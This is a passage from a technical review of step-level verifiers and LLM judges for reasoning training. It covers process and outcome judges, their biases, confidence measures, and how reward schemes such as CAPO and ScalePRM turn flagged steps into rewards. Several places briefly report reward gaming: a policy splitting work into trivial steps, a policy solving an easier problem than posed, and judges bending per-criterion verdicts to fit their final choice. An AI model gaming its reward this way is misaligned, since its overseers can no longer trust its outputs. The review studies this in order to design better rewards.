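The second explanation concerns solutions that make an error and later correct it. Suppose Mia's solution puts the cost of the pens at 5 dollars, then corrects this to 6 and arrives at the right change of 23 dollars. The process judge is trained to stop at the first wrong step and reject the whole solution, so it never evaluates the correction.

To test this, Lee and colleagues used the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right final answer. Both process models did poorly on them, and the larger versions did worse than the smaller ones. The outcome models did better, and improved with size. Lee and colleagues then checked whether the outcome models were only recognising the right answer, by replacing the steps before the last one with steps from other solutions. Their scores dropped sharply, so the scores evidently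 depended on the earlier steps.

However, some solutions with a wrong step reach the right answer without ever fixing the mistake, so they aren't recoveries. A judge that rejects these solutions is right about the reasoning, but this test counts the judge as wrong. *First Try Matters* (2025) suggests that real recoveries are fairly rare. When reasoning models re-examined an answer they had already reached, they mostly confirmed it and seldom corrected it. But models can also correct themselves before they reach a first answer, which this finding doesn't cover.

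*Beyond the First Error* provides a cleaner test because it uses correct solutions that explicitly fix a mistake. Three 7-billion-parameter step scorers had to recognise both these solutions and error-free ones as correct.

| Step scorer | Error-free solutions accepted | Self-corrected solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

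The problem with recoveries is therefore real, but its size varies greatly between models. It also seems to come from the labels rather than the choice between scores and critiques. The researchers trained their own step scorer on labels that mark a successful correction as right, and it reached an F1 of 0.83 on individual steps, compared with 0.77 for the Qwen scorer. The Qwen scorer accepted 97% of the correct steps, but only 63% of the steps it accepted were correct. The new scorer accepted 81% of the correct steps, and 85% of the steps it accepted were correct.

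*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) proposes treating a solution as a graph of statements and removing those that the model has retracted. A verifier then checks only the statements that the argument still depends on. In Mia's corrected solution, this method would remove the claim that the pens cost 5 dollars before the verifier runs.

### What the filter removes

Lee and colleagues' third explanation is specific to the way they trained the process judge. Like ThinkPRM's developers, they kept only critiques that agreed with the labels. An outcome critique needed only its final verdict to agree, while a process critique needed every verdict up to the first error to agree, which is much less likely for a long solution. In the 14 fields, 51% of the outcome critiques passed the filter, but only 28% of the process critiques did. In engineering, where solutions are long, the figures were 37%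 and 13.5%.

The process judge therefore learned from fewer examples than the outcome judge (94,000 compared with 172,000), and its examples were shorter than the test solutions. Lee and colleagues measured this mismatch as the average number of steps one would have to add to or remove from each solution to make the two distributions of lengths the same. The mismatch was 0.5 steps for the outcome judge and 3.1 for the process judge, reaching 12.7 for the process judge in engineering. The process judge's training examples matched the test solutions most closely in mathematics, where it did well.

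Across the 14 fields, the process judge gained less over a majority vote where the mismatch was larger, with a correlation of −0.63. But fields with long solutions also tend to have a large mismatch, so the correlation can't show whether the smaller gains came from length itself or from the missing training examples.

Two attempts to fix the training data made little difference. The first replaced about 60% of the step labels with labels from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The second relaxed the filter, which raised the share of critiques kept from 28% to 45.5% and cut the mismatch from 3.1 to 2.0 steps. Each raised the process judge's accuracy from 64.3% to 64.8%, while the outcome judge scored 70.0%. Neither removed the mismatch, so filtering may still matter, but the experiments don't establish it as the main cause.

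Wrong labels alone don't explain the result either. When the researchers randomly flipped labels in PRM800K, the step scorer's accuracy fell considerably, but the process judge's accuracy was much less affected.

Another difference between training and testing may have contributed. The process judge was trained on flawed solutions that ended at their first wrong step, but it was tested on complete solutions, which continued past the error. Training had therefore never required it to find a mistake in the middle of a text, and long solutions have more text after the mistake. Lee and colleagues didn't test how much this matters.

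### What carries over to a judge that flags every step

Unlike this process judge, CAPO's judge continues past the first error, returns a list instead of a single verdict, and was not trained on filtered critiques. Some of the findings therefore apply to it only in part.

False alarms still accumulate in longer solutions, but they do less damage when the judge lists wrong steps than when a verifier rejects any solution with a flag. With a false-alarm rate of 2% per step, a correct 50-step solution receives one wrong flag on average. That flag would make the verifier reject the whole solution, whereas the list leaves the other 49 steps unaffected. The share of correct steps wrongly flagged stays at 2% regardless of length. Length becomes a problem again if a reward depends on whether the list is empty, or if the judge becomes less accurate on each step because it has more to read.

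Recoveries should also cause less trouble for a judge that continues after finding an error. It can flag the claim that the pens cost 5 dollars and accept the later correction to 6. To do this, it needs labels or instructions that judge each step on its own merits. Step label interference, the tendency to reject further steps after rejecting one, makes this harder.

The filtering problem could be worse for a trained judge of this kind, because its critiques would have to match the labels on every step. If each verdict matches with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, 60% of critiques of 10-step solutions pass the filter, but only 8% of critiques of 50-step solutions do. A general-purpose model avoids this loss because it needs no such training, but Hard2Verify found that models like CAPO's judges are lenient.

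The outcome judge's success is hard to apply here because that judge doesn't locate errors. Being better at choosing the best solution also doesn't necessarily make a judge a better source of training reward. *RRC* (2026) compared generative and discriminative models trained on the same human-preference data, and found that the generative model's large lead in ranking responses mostly disappeared when its scores were used as rewards. Those models judged whole responses rather than steps.

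### The cost of a verdict

Lee and colleagues measured how long each verifier takes per solution. Both scorers needed 0.0005 seconds. The process judge needed 0.031 seconds, about 60 times as long, and the outcome judge needed 0.057, more than 110 times as long. The process judge is faster than the outcome judge because it stops at the first error, so checking every step would remove some of that advantage. For a training group of 16 solutions, a scorer would take 0.008 seconds, the process judge 0.5 and the outcome judge 0.9.

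Their advice weighs these costs against the results:

| Situation | Recommended verifier |
|---|---|
| Short solutions, reliable step labels, little time | Step scorer |
| Long solutions or frequent recoveries | Outcome judge, or outcome scorer if compute is limited |
| Several or changing fields | Outcome judge |
| Unreliable labels | Outcome scorer or outcome judge |
| Strict limits on compute or time | Either scorer |
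| Little training data | Either judge |

The process judge appears only in the last row. But the advice is about choosing among finished solutions, where a verifier that can't locate errors is at no disadvantage. A reward that penalises individual steps has to locate errors, so the realistic choice there is between a step scorer and a process judge.

The better of two verifiers can become the worse one when both are given the same amount of computation. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter outcome scorer with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter outcome judge. Both chose among solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME. Checking 32 solutions once with Heimdall took about 76 times as much computation as scoring them with the smaller model, and over 50% more than generating them. Some of the difference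 between the two verifiers is due to size, since Heimdall is about 20 times as large.

Choosing the solution the scorer rated highest out of 32 gave the right answer 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a majority vote. Combining its scores with the vote raised accuracy to 69.1% and used only 2% more computation than the vote alone. With the same total computation, this combination beat Heimdall by up to 15.3 points, because nearly all the computation went into generating more solutions. Heimdall did better only with larger amounts of computation, when additional solutions no longer helped much.

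The ratio of a judge's compute to a scorer's varies widely with the models and the length of the critiques. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), lists comparisons in which the judge took about 5 times as long as the scorer, and another in which it wrote about 900 tokens instead of one. The survey recommends running a scorer on all the solutions first, then having a judge examine only those that are uncertain, highly ranked or especially important.

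## What biases and noise do the judgements carry?

Some of a judge's errors are random and differ from one critique to the next, so averaging several critiques reduces them. Averaging does not reduce errors whose cause is shared by all the critiques, such as a gap in the model's knowledge or the wording of the prompt.

### Errors that a vote can't remove

As the number of critiques grows, a majority vote converges on the verdict the model gives more than half the time, whether or not that verdict is correct. If each critique independently has a 0.7 probability of catching a multiplication error, a majority of five catches it 84% of the time, so voting helps.

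Suppose a solution claims that the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … converges because its terms approach zero. The terms of a convergent series must approach zero, but the converse is false, and this series grows without limit. If the judging model makes the same mistake, each critique might catch the error with probability 0.1. A majority vote of five critiques would then catch it less than 1% of the time, and 92% of the time the vote would be 5 to 0 or 4 to 1 in favor of the step, so anyone who looked only at the votes would think the step was safe.

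Language-model judges have approved steps that misuse theorems. In one example from Pandit and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 invoked Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which describes how evenly the fractional parts of an irrational number's multiples are spread. The human annotators objected that the proof didn't specify the estimate it needed, but the judge, Seed-OSS-36B, approved the step.

The annotation test in *ScalePRM* gives a rough idea of how much error repeated checks share. Nearly half of a single check's disagreement with the researchers' own labels remained after a vote among 16 checks, although some of that may be due to debatable labels. Pandit and colleagues found almost no gain from voting with gpt-oss-20B, which would make sense if its checks shared most of their errors.

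Asking the same model to review its own critique helps less than voting. In *ScalePRM*, the verifier looked for missed mistakes and false alarms in its first critique, then merged the critique and the review. This raised the trained judge's ProcessBench score by 1.9 points, compared with 3.6 for a vote over 16 checks, but took far less computation.

### The pull of the final answer

A judge that knows the correct answer may grade the steps by whether the solution reaches it. *ScalePRM* gives this as the reason that labels from a verifier that saw the answer produced a slightly worse judge than voted labels. It says such a verifier passes flawed steps when the final answer is right and faults sound steps when the answer is wrong. If Mia's solution wrote 3 × 2 = 5 but still reached the correct answer of 23 dollars, the verifier would overlook the miscalculation. If the solution ended with 18.10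 instead, the verifier might fault the correct addition in step 3.

The researchers don't report how often this happens. Their scores also don't show that seeing the answer does harm overall, because the voted labels apparently also came from more checks. The table therefore adds single checks made without the answer. The scores are balanced F1 on ProcessBench for two kinds of judge trained on each set of labels.

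| How the verifier made the labels | Judge that only labels steps | Judge that explains each label |
|---|---|---|
| One check, answer hidden | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, answer shown | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Vote among 16 checks, answer hidden | 67.5 | 65.7 |

With one check each, showing the two judges the answer raised their scores by 2.5 and 3.4 points, and both improved on all four parts of ProcessBench. Seeing the answer may still distort some verdicts.

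This is consistent with the argument of Xie and colleagues that a reference makes errors easier to locate. Their own ablation is less informative. The policy's overall average was nearly the same with and without references. With references, its average was slightly higher in mathematics (33.1 instead of 32.4) and slightly lower in general reasoning (42.9 instead of 43.5). The paper's main results give a mathematics average of 33.7 for what appears to be the same setup with references, so differences of this size could easily be chance.

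The type of reference may matter too. *ScalePRM* showed its verifier the final answer, while CAPO's prompt contains a full worked solution. If Mia's solution reaches 23 dollars despite the miscalculation, the matching final answer could lead the judge to pass every step. A worked solution also states that the pens cost 6 dollars, which contradicts step 2. CAPO partly loses this advantage because its prompt asks for the overall verdict first.

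### Coherent solutions to the wrong problem

A solution can be consistent throughout and still be wrong because the policy misread the problem. Suppose a policy writes that Mia buys 2 pens for 4 dollars, so the goods cost 28 dollars, the discount brings that to 25.20, and the change is 24.80. Every calculation is correct and each step follows from the one before, so the judge can find the error only by comparing the solution with the problem, in which Mia buys 3 pens.

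Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) report in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* that deleting the problem statement barely changed reward models' scores, while altering numbers, disrupting the flow of the reasoning or cutting solutions short changed them considerably. They conclude that these models mainly assess coherence and may be better at ranking solutions than at verifying their logic.

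This evidence is suggestive, but a good judge could also give similar verdicts on many solutions with the problem deleted, because many errors are visible without it. For example, 3 × 2 = 5 is wrong regardless of what Mia bought. A stricter test would use solutions like the one about 2 pens, which are sound except that they answer a different question.

The solution that overlooked the word "each" in the streaming-service problem was such a case, and the verifier that wrote a critique first caught the error. Writing a critique can therefore lead the judge to compare the solution with the problem statement, but one chosen example isn't enough to tell how reliably it does so. The weakness matters for training because a policy could earn reward by correctly solving an easier problem than the one it was given.

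### Judges of their own solutions

A model may miss errors in its own solutions because the misconceptions that caused them are still present when it checks. Pandit and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge their own and one another's solutions.

Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. GPT-5 also accepted more of the correct steps in its own solutions, though the difference was smaller. This can't just be because one model's steps are easier to accept, since each judge favoured its own. However, accepting a correct step is the right verdict, and a model may find its own style of argument easier to follow.

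A harmful bias toward a model's own solutions would show up in how it judges wrong steps. Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. This could be a blind spot, or Gemini's errors may just be harder to spot, since GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions and not on its own. Claude Sonnet 4's judgements are weak evidence either way, because it approved most steps regardless of which model wrote them.

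The experiment doesn't cover the usual arrangement in CAPO, where the judge and the policy are different models from the same family. Xie and colleagues use a Qwen judge for Qwen policies and a Llama judge for Llama policies, and take the success of both pairings as evidence that the method isn't sensitive to the choice of judge. But models from one family are likely to share training data, and possibly misconceptions. Training a Llama policy with the Qwen judge, and a Qwen policy with the Llama judge, would help show whether sharing a family matters.

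### Wording and format

Khalifa and colleagues found that changing a few words in the instructions could shift an untrained judge's score on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench by 3 to 4 points. That is about as much as *ScalePRM* gained by replacing one critique with a vote among 16. Voting doesn't remove this effect, because all the critiques from one prompt share it.

The format of the question can change the kind of error a judge makes. On Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, one of CAPO's judges, to name the first wrong step. Their scores imply that it raised many false alarms, accepting only about 43% of the fully correct solutions, and located about 10% of the first errors. When the prompt asked for a verdict on every step, the same model was lenient, accepting about 90% of the correct solutions and locating about 6% of the errors. CAPO's prompt differs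 from both, so these figures don't predict how the model behaves in CAPO.

Xie and colleagues didn't tune their prompt heavily. They report that telling the judge to assess each step independently helped in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures.

An untrained judge sometimes gives no usable verdict, for instance because it gets stuck in a loop. In Khalifa and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on 1,000 good critiques made such failures much rarer in three of the four models, but slightly more common in QwQ-32B-Preview. If a training program treats an unreadable reply as an empty list of errors, a formatting failure counts as approval of every step.

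### Does the critique explain the verdict?

A critique can influence the verdict only if the judge writes it first, and experiments show that asking for one first changes the verdicts. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, had Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct judge 1,152 steps from PRM800K, one at a time. When it answered directly, it mostly reported no error. Reasoning first made it flag more steps, which raised its F1 score for finding wrong steps from 35 to 40 but lowered its overall accuracy from 84% to 77%. Approving every step would have been 89% accurate, because only 11% were wrong.

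Explanations don't always improve the verdicts. In the *ScalePRM* table above, the judge that explains its labels scored 2 to 4 points lower than the one that doesn't, whatever the source of the labels. GenPRM, however, gained 15 points from writing a critique, possibly because, unlike ScalePRM's judge, it started from a model with extra training in long reasoning.

A correct verdict also doesn't guarantee a sound critique. The clearest evidence comes from judges that compare two responses to a request and pick the better one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared their critiques with human-written ones. In many models, 20% to 30% of the correct choices came with a flawed critique. The figure was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge. Some of the flawed critiques were false, while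 others raised a minor point and missed the main fault.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of possible verdicts. With two options, a guess is right half the time, so a correct choice is weak evidence of sound reasoning. They found the mismatch was rare when models solved MATH problems, where a guess is much less likely to be right.

Judges of steps fall between these cases. A yes-or-no verdict on a whole solution is as easy to guess as a choice between two responses. Ten steps have 1,024 possible sets of verdicts, so identifying exactly which steps are wrong is good evidence that the judge checked them. But if all ten steps are correct, a judge that approves everything gets every verdict right without checking. Kong and colleagues found this problem in mathematics too, where judges scored lower when their reasons also had to be sound.

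Training a judge only on its final verdict can make the critique worse. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained judges that list criteria, compare two responses on each criterion and then choose the better response. After supervised training on example evaluations, they tried two kinds of reinforcement learning. The table shows the results as percentages, measured against evaluations based on human feedback.

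| Training | Correct final choices | Correct verdicts on single criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Example evaluations only | 72.8 | 58.6 |
| Then reward for the final choice | 74.9 | 54.3 |
| Then reward for the choice, with supervision of the evaluation | 76.7 | 65.8 |

Rewarding the judge only for its final choice improved its choices but made its verdicts on individual criteria less accurate. The judge had learned to adjust those verdicts to fit the response it was going to pick. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues trained a separate model to compare two responses on one criterion at a time. This model doesn't see the judge's other verdicts or its final choice, so it can't copy them. The judge earns additional reward for each criterion on which its verdict matches the separate model's. High-quality lists of criteria, available only during training, also guide what the judge looks for.

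Removing the reward for single criteria cut accuracy on them from 65.8% to 56.5%, so that reward accounts for most of the improvement. Wang and colleagues also trained better judges by giving extra reward when a correct choice came with a critique that made the same main points as a human one.

Neither study trained a judge of mathematical steps this way, but the risk is similar if the reward depends only on the verdicts. A remedy like Chen and colleagues' would have a second model check each step without seeing the judge's overall conclusion.

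Checking critiques is hard to automate. Wang and colleagues asked two models whether critiques were sound, using 49 hand-labelled examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5 mini 49%. When the models instead compared each critique's main points with those of a human critique, their accuracy rose to 92% and 86%. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a model can check a critique much more accurately when it has a good one for comparison.

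### Do confidence estimates expose wrong verdicts?

If a judge were less confident when it was wrong, a training program could ignore its least certain verdicts. The simplest measure of confidence is the probability the model assigns to "yes" or "no" after its critique. Khalifa and colleagues found that these probabilities tend to be close to 0 or 1, so they give little indication of doubt.

The verdict may not reflect doubts in the critique either. One of their examples is a solution in which cutting a small cube from the corner of a block leaves its surface area unchanged. ThinkPRM labels all four steps correct, then writes that such a cut can sometimes change the surface area, and finally concludes that the result seems to hold. The labels are right, but a program that reads only the labels would miss the doubt.

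Ye and colleagues measured how much the critiques disagree. They sampled ten critiques of a step and averaged the probability of "wrong" over them. If this average is p, the uncertainty is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 when the critiques are evenly split and 0 when they all agree with full confidence.

To test the measure, they calculated how often a wrong verdict had a higher uncertainty than a right one. Chance would give a score of 0.5, and a perfect measure would score 1. Theirs scored 0.68, better than chance but far from reliable. Two other measures did worse than chance. One, based on the average probability of the critiques' tokens, scored 0.41. The other, the model's own estimate of how likely its verdict was to be true, scored 0.33, so the model tended to express more confidence in its wrong verdicts than in its right ones.

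Discarding uncertain verdicts therefore helped only a little. Averaged over different cut-offs, the F1 score for finding wrong steps was 0.35 when the researchers used the new measure to choose which verdicts to discard, and 0.28 when they discarded verdicts at random. They tested only one model, from 2024, so newer judges may indicate their uncertainty more accurately.

Ye and colleagues also measured disagreement between critiques separately from doubt within each one. Disagreement alone identified wrong verdicts almost as well as the full measure. They take this as a sign that most of the errors they could detect come from gaps in the model's knowledge. But disagreement may also do so well because individual critiques rarely express doubt, as Khalifa and colleagues found, which would leave disagreement as almost the only signal.

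Measures of disagreement have the same limitation as voting, because they can detect an error only if the critiques differ. Suppose seven of ten critiques flag the multiplication slip from the start of this section, each with full confidence. The majority is right, and H is 0.88. If one critique in ten flags the misused theorem, the majority is wrong, but H is 0.47, and if none flags it, H is 0. A program that selected the verdict with the lower H would therefore keep the wrong verdict on the theorem and discard the right one on the multiplication.

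## How do flagged steps become a training reward, and does training improve?

A training program can use a list of wrong steps by giving the tokens in those steps a lower reward. In most published experiments, policies trained with a judge score a few percentage points higher than policies trained only on final answers. The gain varies between models, and some of it comes from benchmarks with very few problems. The policies in the experiments below have between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

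### CAPO's reward for each token

Xie and colleagues combine the check of the final answer and the judge's list in one formula:

token reward = 2 × (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) − (1 if the token is in a flagged step, otherwise 0)

A token can therefore earn one of four rewards:

| | Token in an unflagged step | Token in a flagged step |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | +2 | +1 |
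| Wrong final answer | 0 | −1 |

The reward for a right answer is larger than the penalty for a flagged step, so every token in a solution with the right answer gets a higher reward than any token in a solution with a wrong one. CAPO then computes each token's advantage from the mean and standard deviation of the token rewards across all solutions in the group.

Suppose a group contains Mia's failed solution and one fully correct solution, each with five steps of ten tokens, and the judge flags steps 2 and 4 of the failed one. The 50 tokens in the correct solution get a reward of +2, the 30 tokens in the failed solution's unflagged steps get 0, and the 20 tokens in its flagged steps get −1. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 1.25, so the advantages are +0.96, −0.64 and −1.44 respectively. GRPO would give +1 to every token in the correct solution and −1 to every token in the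 failed one.

CAPO thus discourages the two mistakes more than twice as strongly as the steps around them. It still discourages the correct step, 4 × 6 = 24, but less than GRPO does.

The formula also gives some mistakes a positive advantage. Suppose the other solution in the group writes 3 × 2 = 5 but still reaches 23 dollars, and the judge flags that step. The flagged tokens get a reward of +1, which is above the group's mean of 0.7, so their advantage is +0.25. The update makes the miscalculation slightly more likely, but far less so than GRPO would, because GRPO would give it an advantage of +1. On easier problems, where most solutions succeed, the mean rises above 1 and the same step gets a negative advantage.

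CAPO differs most from GRPO when every solution in a group succeeds or every one fails. Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from such groups. If both solutions fail in the way Mia's does, CAPO gives the sound steps an advantage of +0.82 and the mistakes −1.22. The policy can therefore learn from problems it never solves, but the signal then depends entirely on the judge.

In the opposite case, all 16 solutions of this length are correct and the judge flags one step in one of them. Nearly all tokens earn +2, so the standard deviation is tiny and the flagged tokens get an advantage of −8.9. GRPO's limits on a single update reduce the effect, but a false alarm in an otherwise perfect group still has much more weight than a real mistake in a group with both correct and incorrect solutions.

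### CAPO's results

Xie and colleagues trained four policies on mathematical problems and tested them on mathematics and on general multiple-choice questions, most of them about science. For Qwen2.5-7B, they report an average of 37.0% over seven benchmarks with CAPO, compared with 34.5% for GRPO and 34.7% for supervised fine-tuning alone. Some of the published averages for the two larger policies don't match the individual scores, so the table below uses plain averages of those scores, over six benchmarks for the two smaller policies and seven for the two larger ones. In the first CAPO column, the judge writes a single critique, always choosing the most probable next token. The other two CAPO columns combine four critiques.

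| Policy | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | CAPO, one critique | CAPO, intersection | CAPO, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 13.3 | 15.9 | 16.9 | 18.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.3 | 31.3 | 31.1 | 32.3 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-3B | 24.3 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 29.4 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.6 | 35.4 | 37.2 | 36.9 | 37.4 |

CAPO beats GRPO by 1 to 3 points when each policy uses its better voting rule. It does no better than GRPO on two of the four policies when it uses only one critique. The better rule differs between policies and was chosen after seeing the results, so the gains are somewhat larger than a user should expect.

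For Qwen2.5-7B, about half of the improvement comes from AIME 2024, where the score rose from 3.6% to 10.8%. That benchmark has only 30 problems, so the rise amounts to about two more right answers. Scores on it are also unstable. CAPO with intersection scored 7.1% in the main results and 4.2% in a later experiment with apparently the same setup. The gains of 3.5 points on 500 problems from MATH and 3.8 points on OlympiadBench are better evidence. The policy didn't improve on general reasoning.

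Llama-3-1B's gain, by contrast, comes mostly from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the score rose from 21.6% under GRPO to 34.0% under CAPO. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the GRPO-trained model probably failed to give a readable answer to many questions, and part of CAPO's gain may come from better formatting.

The baseline is the main reason for caution. Both Qwen policies began reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model, and GRPO hardly changed their average scores. Ordinary outcome rewards usually help more. In *ScalePRM*, they raised the average of another 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy from 34.5% to 43.9% on a different set of benchmarks. That policy was specialized in mathematics, and its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 50 times the one Xie and colleagues used. Although they trained every model until it stopped improving,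 CAPO may have done better partly because it gets a signal from groups that GRPO ignores, which would matter more when updates are very small. Comparing the two methods at several learning rates would test this explanation.

One control supports the idea that locating the errors matters. Xie and colleagues also trained with GRPO on a reward that combined the answer check with a large language model's judgment of the whole solution. This scored within half a point of ordinary GRPO on all four policies, so adding that judgment was not enough to produce CAPO's gains in this setup.

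### How large the penalty should be

Because the advantage is divided by the standard deviation, only the ratio of the two weights matters much. Xie and colleagues kept the answer's weight at 2 and tried four penalties on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The last two columns are again plain averages of the published scores.

| Penalty | Flagged token, right answer | Flagged token, wrong answer | Mathematics | All six benchmarks |
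|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.9 | −0.1 | 29.3 | 31.4 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | 30.2 | 32.1 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 29.5 | 31.2 |
| 5 | −3 | −5 | 26.2 | 29.6 |

GRPO, which has no penalty, averaged 28.8% in mathematics and 31.3% overall. A penalty of 1 did best, but the first three settings are within a point of one another, and their order could change in another run. The result for a penalty of 5 is clearer, and it was worse than training without a judge. The policy's solutions grew longer and their reward per token rose, but accuracy fell.

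Xie and colleagues explain the ranking by the order of the four rewards, for sound and flagged steps in right and wrong solutions. With a penalty of 2, a flagged step in a right solution earns the same as a sound step in a wrong one. With a penalty of 5, the flagged step earns less. They also suggest that step penalties help mainly late in training, when many solutions reach the right answer and differ only in the quality of their reasoning. A weak policy can produce correct steps without getting closer to an answer.

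The judge's accuracy also changes the effective size of the penalty. If it flags a wrong step with probability h and a correct step with probability f, wrong steps lose on average

penalty × (h − f)

more than correct ones. At the rates Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct showed on Hard2Verify (15.3% and 3.2%), a penalty of 1 would have an average effect of only 0.12. The effect still has the right sign. Over thousands of solutions, random false alarms and misses largely average out, which may be why a lenient judge can improve a policy at all. Mistakes that the judge makes consistently don't average out, and the policy learns from them as if they were correct.

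### Four rewards from one judge

CAPO still needs a known answer for each problem. *ScalePRM* removes this requirement by training policies with those of its judges that were trained on voted labels. The judge labels each step and then classifies the whole solution as correct or incorrect. *ScalePRM* tests four ways of turning this output into a reward.

The simplest, the process-aware reward, uses only the final verdict, y, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

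reward = y

The program converts the reward into an advantage, A, as in GRPO, so every token of a solution has the same advantage. The judge's analysis of the steps can affect the reward only by influencing the verdict.

The step-augmented reward adds the share of steps that the judge accepts. If it accepts k of n steps,

reward = 0.4 × k ÷ n + 0.6 × y

A fully correct solution earns 1, Mia's earns 0.4 × 3/5 = 0.24, and a failed solution with no correct step earns 0. This reward ranks failed solutions by how much of the work is sound, but still gives one number to the whole solution. Under both rewards, a solution in the wrong format earns 0.

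The selective advantage starts from A and cancels it wherever it disagrees with the judge's label on the step:

- A token keeps A if A is positive or zero and its step is correct, or if A is negative and its step is wrong.
- Otherwise, its advantage is 0.

The update then discourages only steps 2 and 4 in Mia's solution. It ignores wrong steps in solutions that the judge accepts as a whole.

The global step reward, which *ScalePRM* takes from earlier work, gives each correct step +1/n and each wrong step −1/n. The program normalizes these values over all steps in the group. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the normalized values, a token in step k receives

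advantage = 0.8 × A + 0.2 × (z_k + z_(k+1) + … + z_n)

The sum runs to the end of the solution, so a step gets credit or blame for everything that follows it. The next table shows the advantages that these rewards and CAPO's give for a group made up of Mia's solution and one fully correct solution. With only two solutions, the step-augmented reward gives the same advantages as the process-aware reward.

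| Step | Process-aware | CAPO | Selective | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of the correct solution | +1 | +0.96 | +1 | +1.3 to +0.9 |
| 1. 4 × 6 = 24 (right) | −1 | −0.64 | 0 | −1.3 |
| 2. 3 × 2 = 5 (wrong) | −1 | −1.44 | −1 | −1.4 |
| 3. Total 29 (right) | −1 | −0.64 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 4. Discount added (wrong) | −1 | −1.44 | −1 | −1.1 |
| 5. Change 18.10 (right) | −1 | −0.64 | 0 | −0.7 |

The global reward penalizes Mia's correct first step almost as much as the miscalculation that follows it, because both mistakes come after the first step. This would make sense if the first step had led to the mistakes, but it didn't. The selective advantage comes closest to penalizing only the mistakes.

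### Training without known answers

*ScalePRM* first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions by a 72-billion-parameter model, so that the smaller model would write its steps in a format the judge could read. It then trained the smaller model on 17,000 problems, with 16 solutions per problem. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematical benchmarks for the process-aware reward and for RLVR. The first column gives accuracy on one attempt per problem, with the policy always picking the most probable token. The second gives the average over 16 random attempts.

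| Training reward | One attempt | Average of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 34.5 | 34.6 |
| RLVR | 43.9 | 41.4 |
| Judge that only labels steps | 44.1 | 40.3 |
| Judge that writes critiques | 47.4 | 45.2 |

Training with rewards from the critique-writing judge led to higher accuracy than training with rewards based on known answers, by 3.5 points with one attempt and 3.7 with 16. It led on all six benchmarks in both settings. Because some models improve even under meaningless rewards, the researchers also tried rewards decided by a coin flip, which left accuracy at its starting level.

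A fallible judge could beat a check that is always right about the answer, possibly because the judge rejects some solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which RLVR rewards in full. The judge can also distinguish between solutions when all 16 have the right answer or all 16 have a wrong one. It also brings in knowledge from a larger model, because its labels and critiques came from Qwen3-32B. The result shows that a stronger model's checks can replace an answer key, but it doesn't show what happens when no stronger model exists.

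It also doesn't show that finer credit assignment helps, because the process-aware reward gives every token in a solution the same advantage. The evidence on that comes from comparing the four rewards with the same critique-writing judge on MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. During training, the selective advantage reached 44.0%, the global step reward 41.2% and the process-aware reward 41.1%, compared with 38.0% for RLVR. The step-augmented reward did worst of the four because the policy learned to split its work into trivial steps.

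Identifying the wrong steps during training helped in one of three cases. The selective advantage added about 3 points, roughly as much as the judge's overall verdict added to RLVR. These figures come from training curves for a single policy, and two of the three benchmarks have 30 problems each.

### Another judge, and web pages instead of mathematics

Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BoT-GRPO*, tested a similar idea with other models. For mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 marks each step as definitely correct, definitely incorrect or uncertain. After the first incorrect step, the program treats all later steps as uncertain. The reward is

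token reward = 3 × (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × e ÷ n

where n is the number of steps and e is +1, −1 or 0 for the three marks. A small additional term rewards correct formatting.

In Mia's solution, step 1 earns 0.1, step 2 earns −0.1, and the other steps earn 0, including step 4, which contains an independent mistake. These step rewards are small next to the 3 points for the answer. In the group with one correct solution, the advantages in Mia's solution would be −0.94 for step 1, −1.06 for step 2 and −1.00 for the others, which hardly differ from the advantages under GRPO.

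The experiments used 933 problems from past AIME contests, with a fifth held out for testing. Qwen2.5-3B trained with this reward reached 9.6% accuracy on a single attempt, compared with 6.6% under GRPO. The share of problems it solved within four attempts was 20.6%, compared with 15.1%, and training took about half as many steps as GRPO. Two other small models also did better with this reward than under GRPO.

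Much of this gain could come from groups in which every solution fails. The policy solved few problems even in four attempts, so such groups must have been common. If two solutions fail in Mia's way, dividing by the very small standard deviation turns the rewards of 0.1 and −0.1 into advantages of +1.58 and −1.58. The judge's marks then have a large effect in groups where the final answers give GRPO no training signal.

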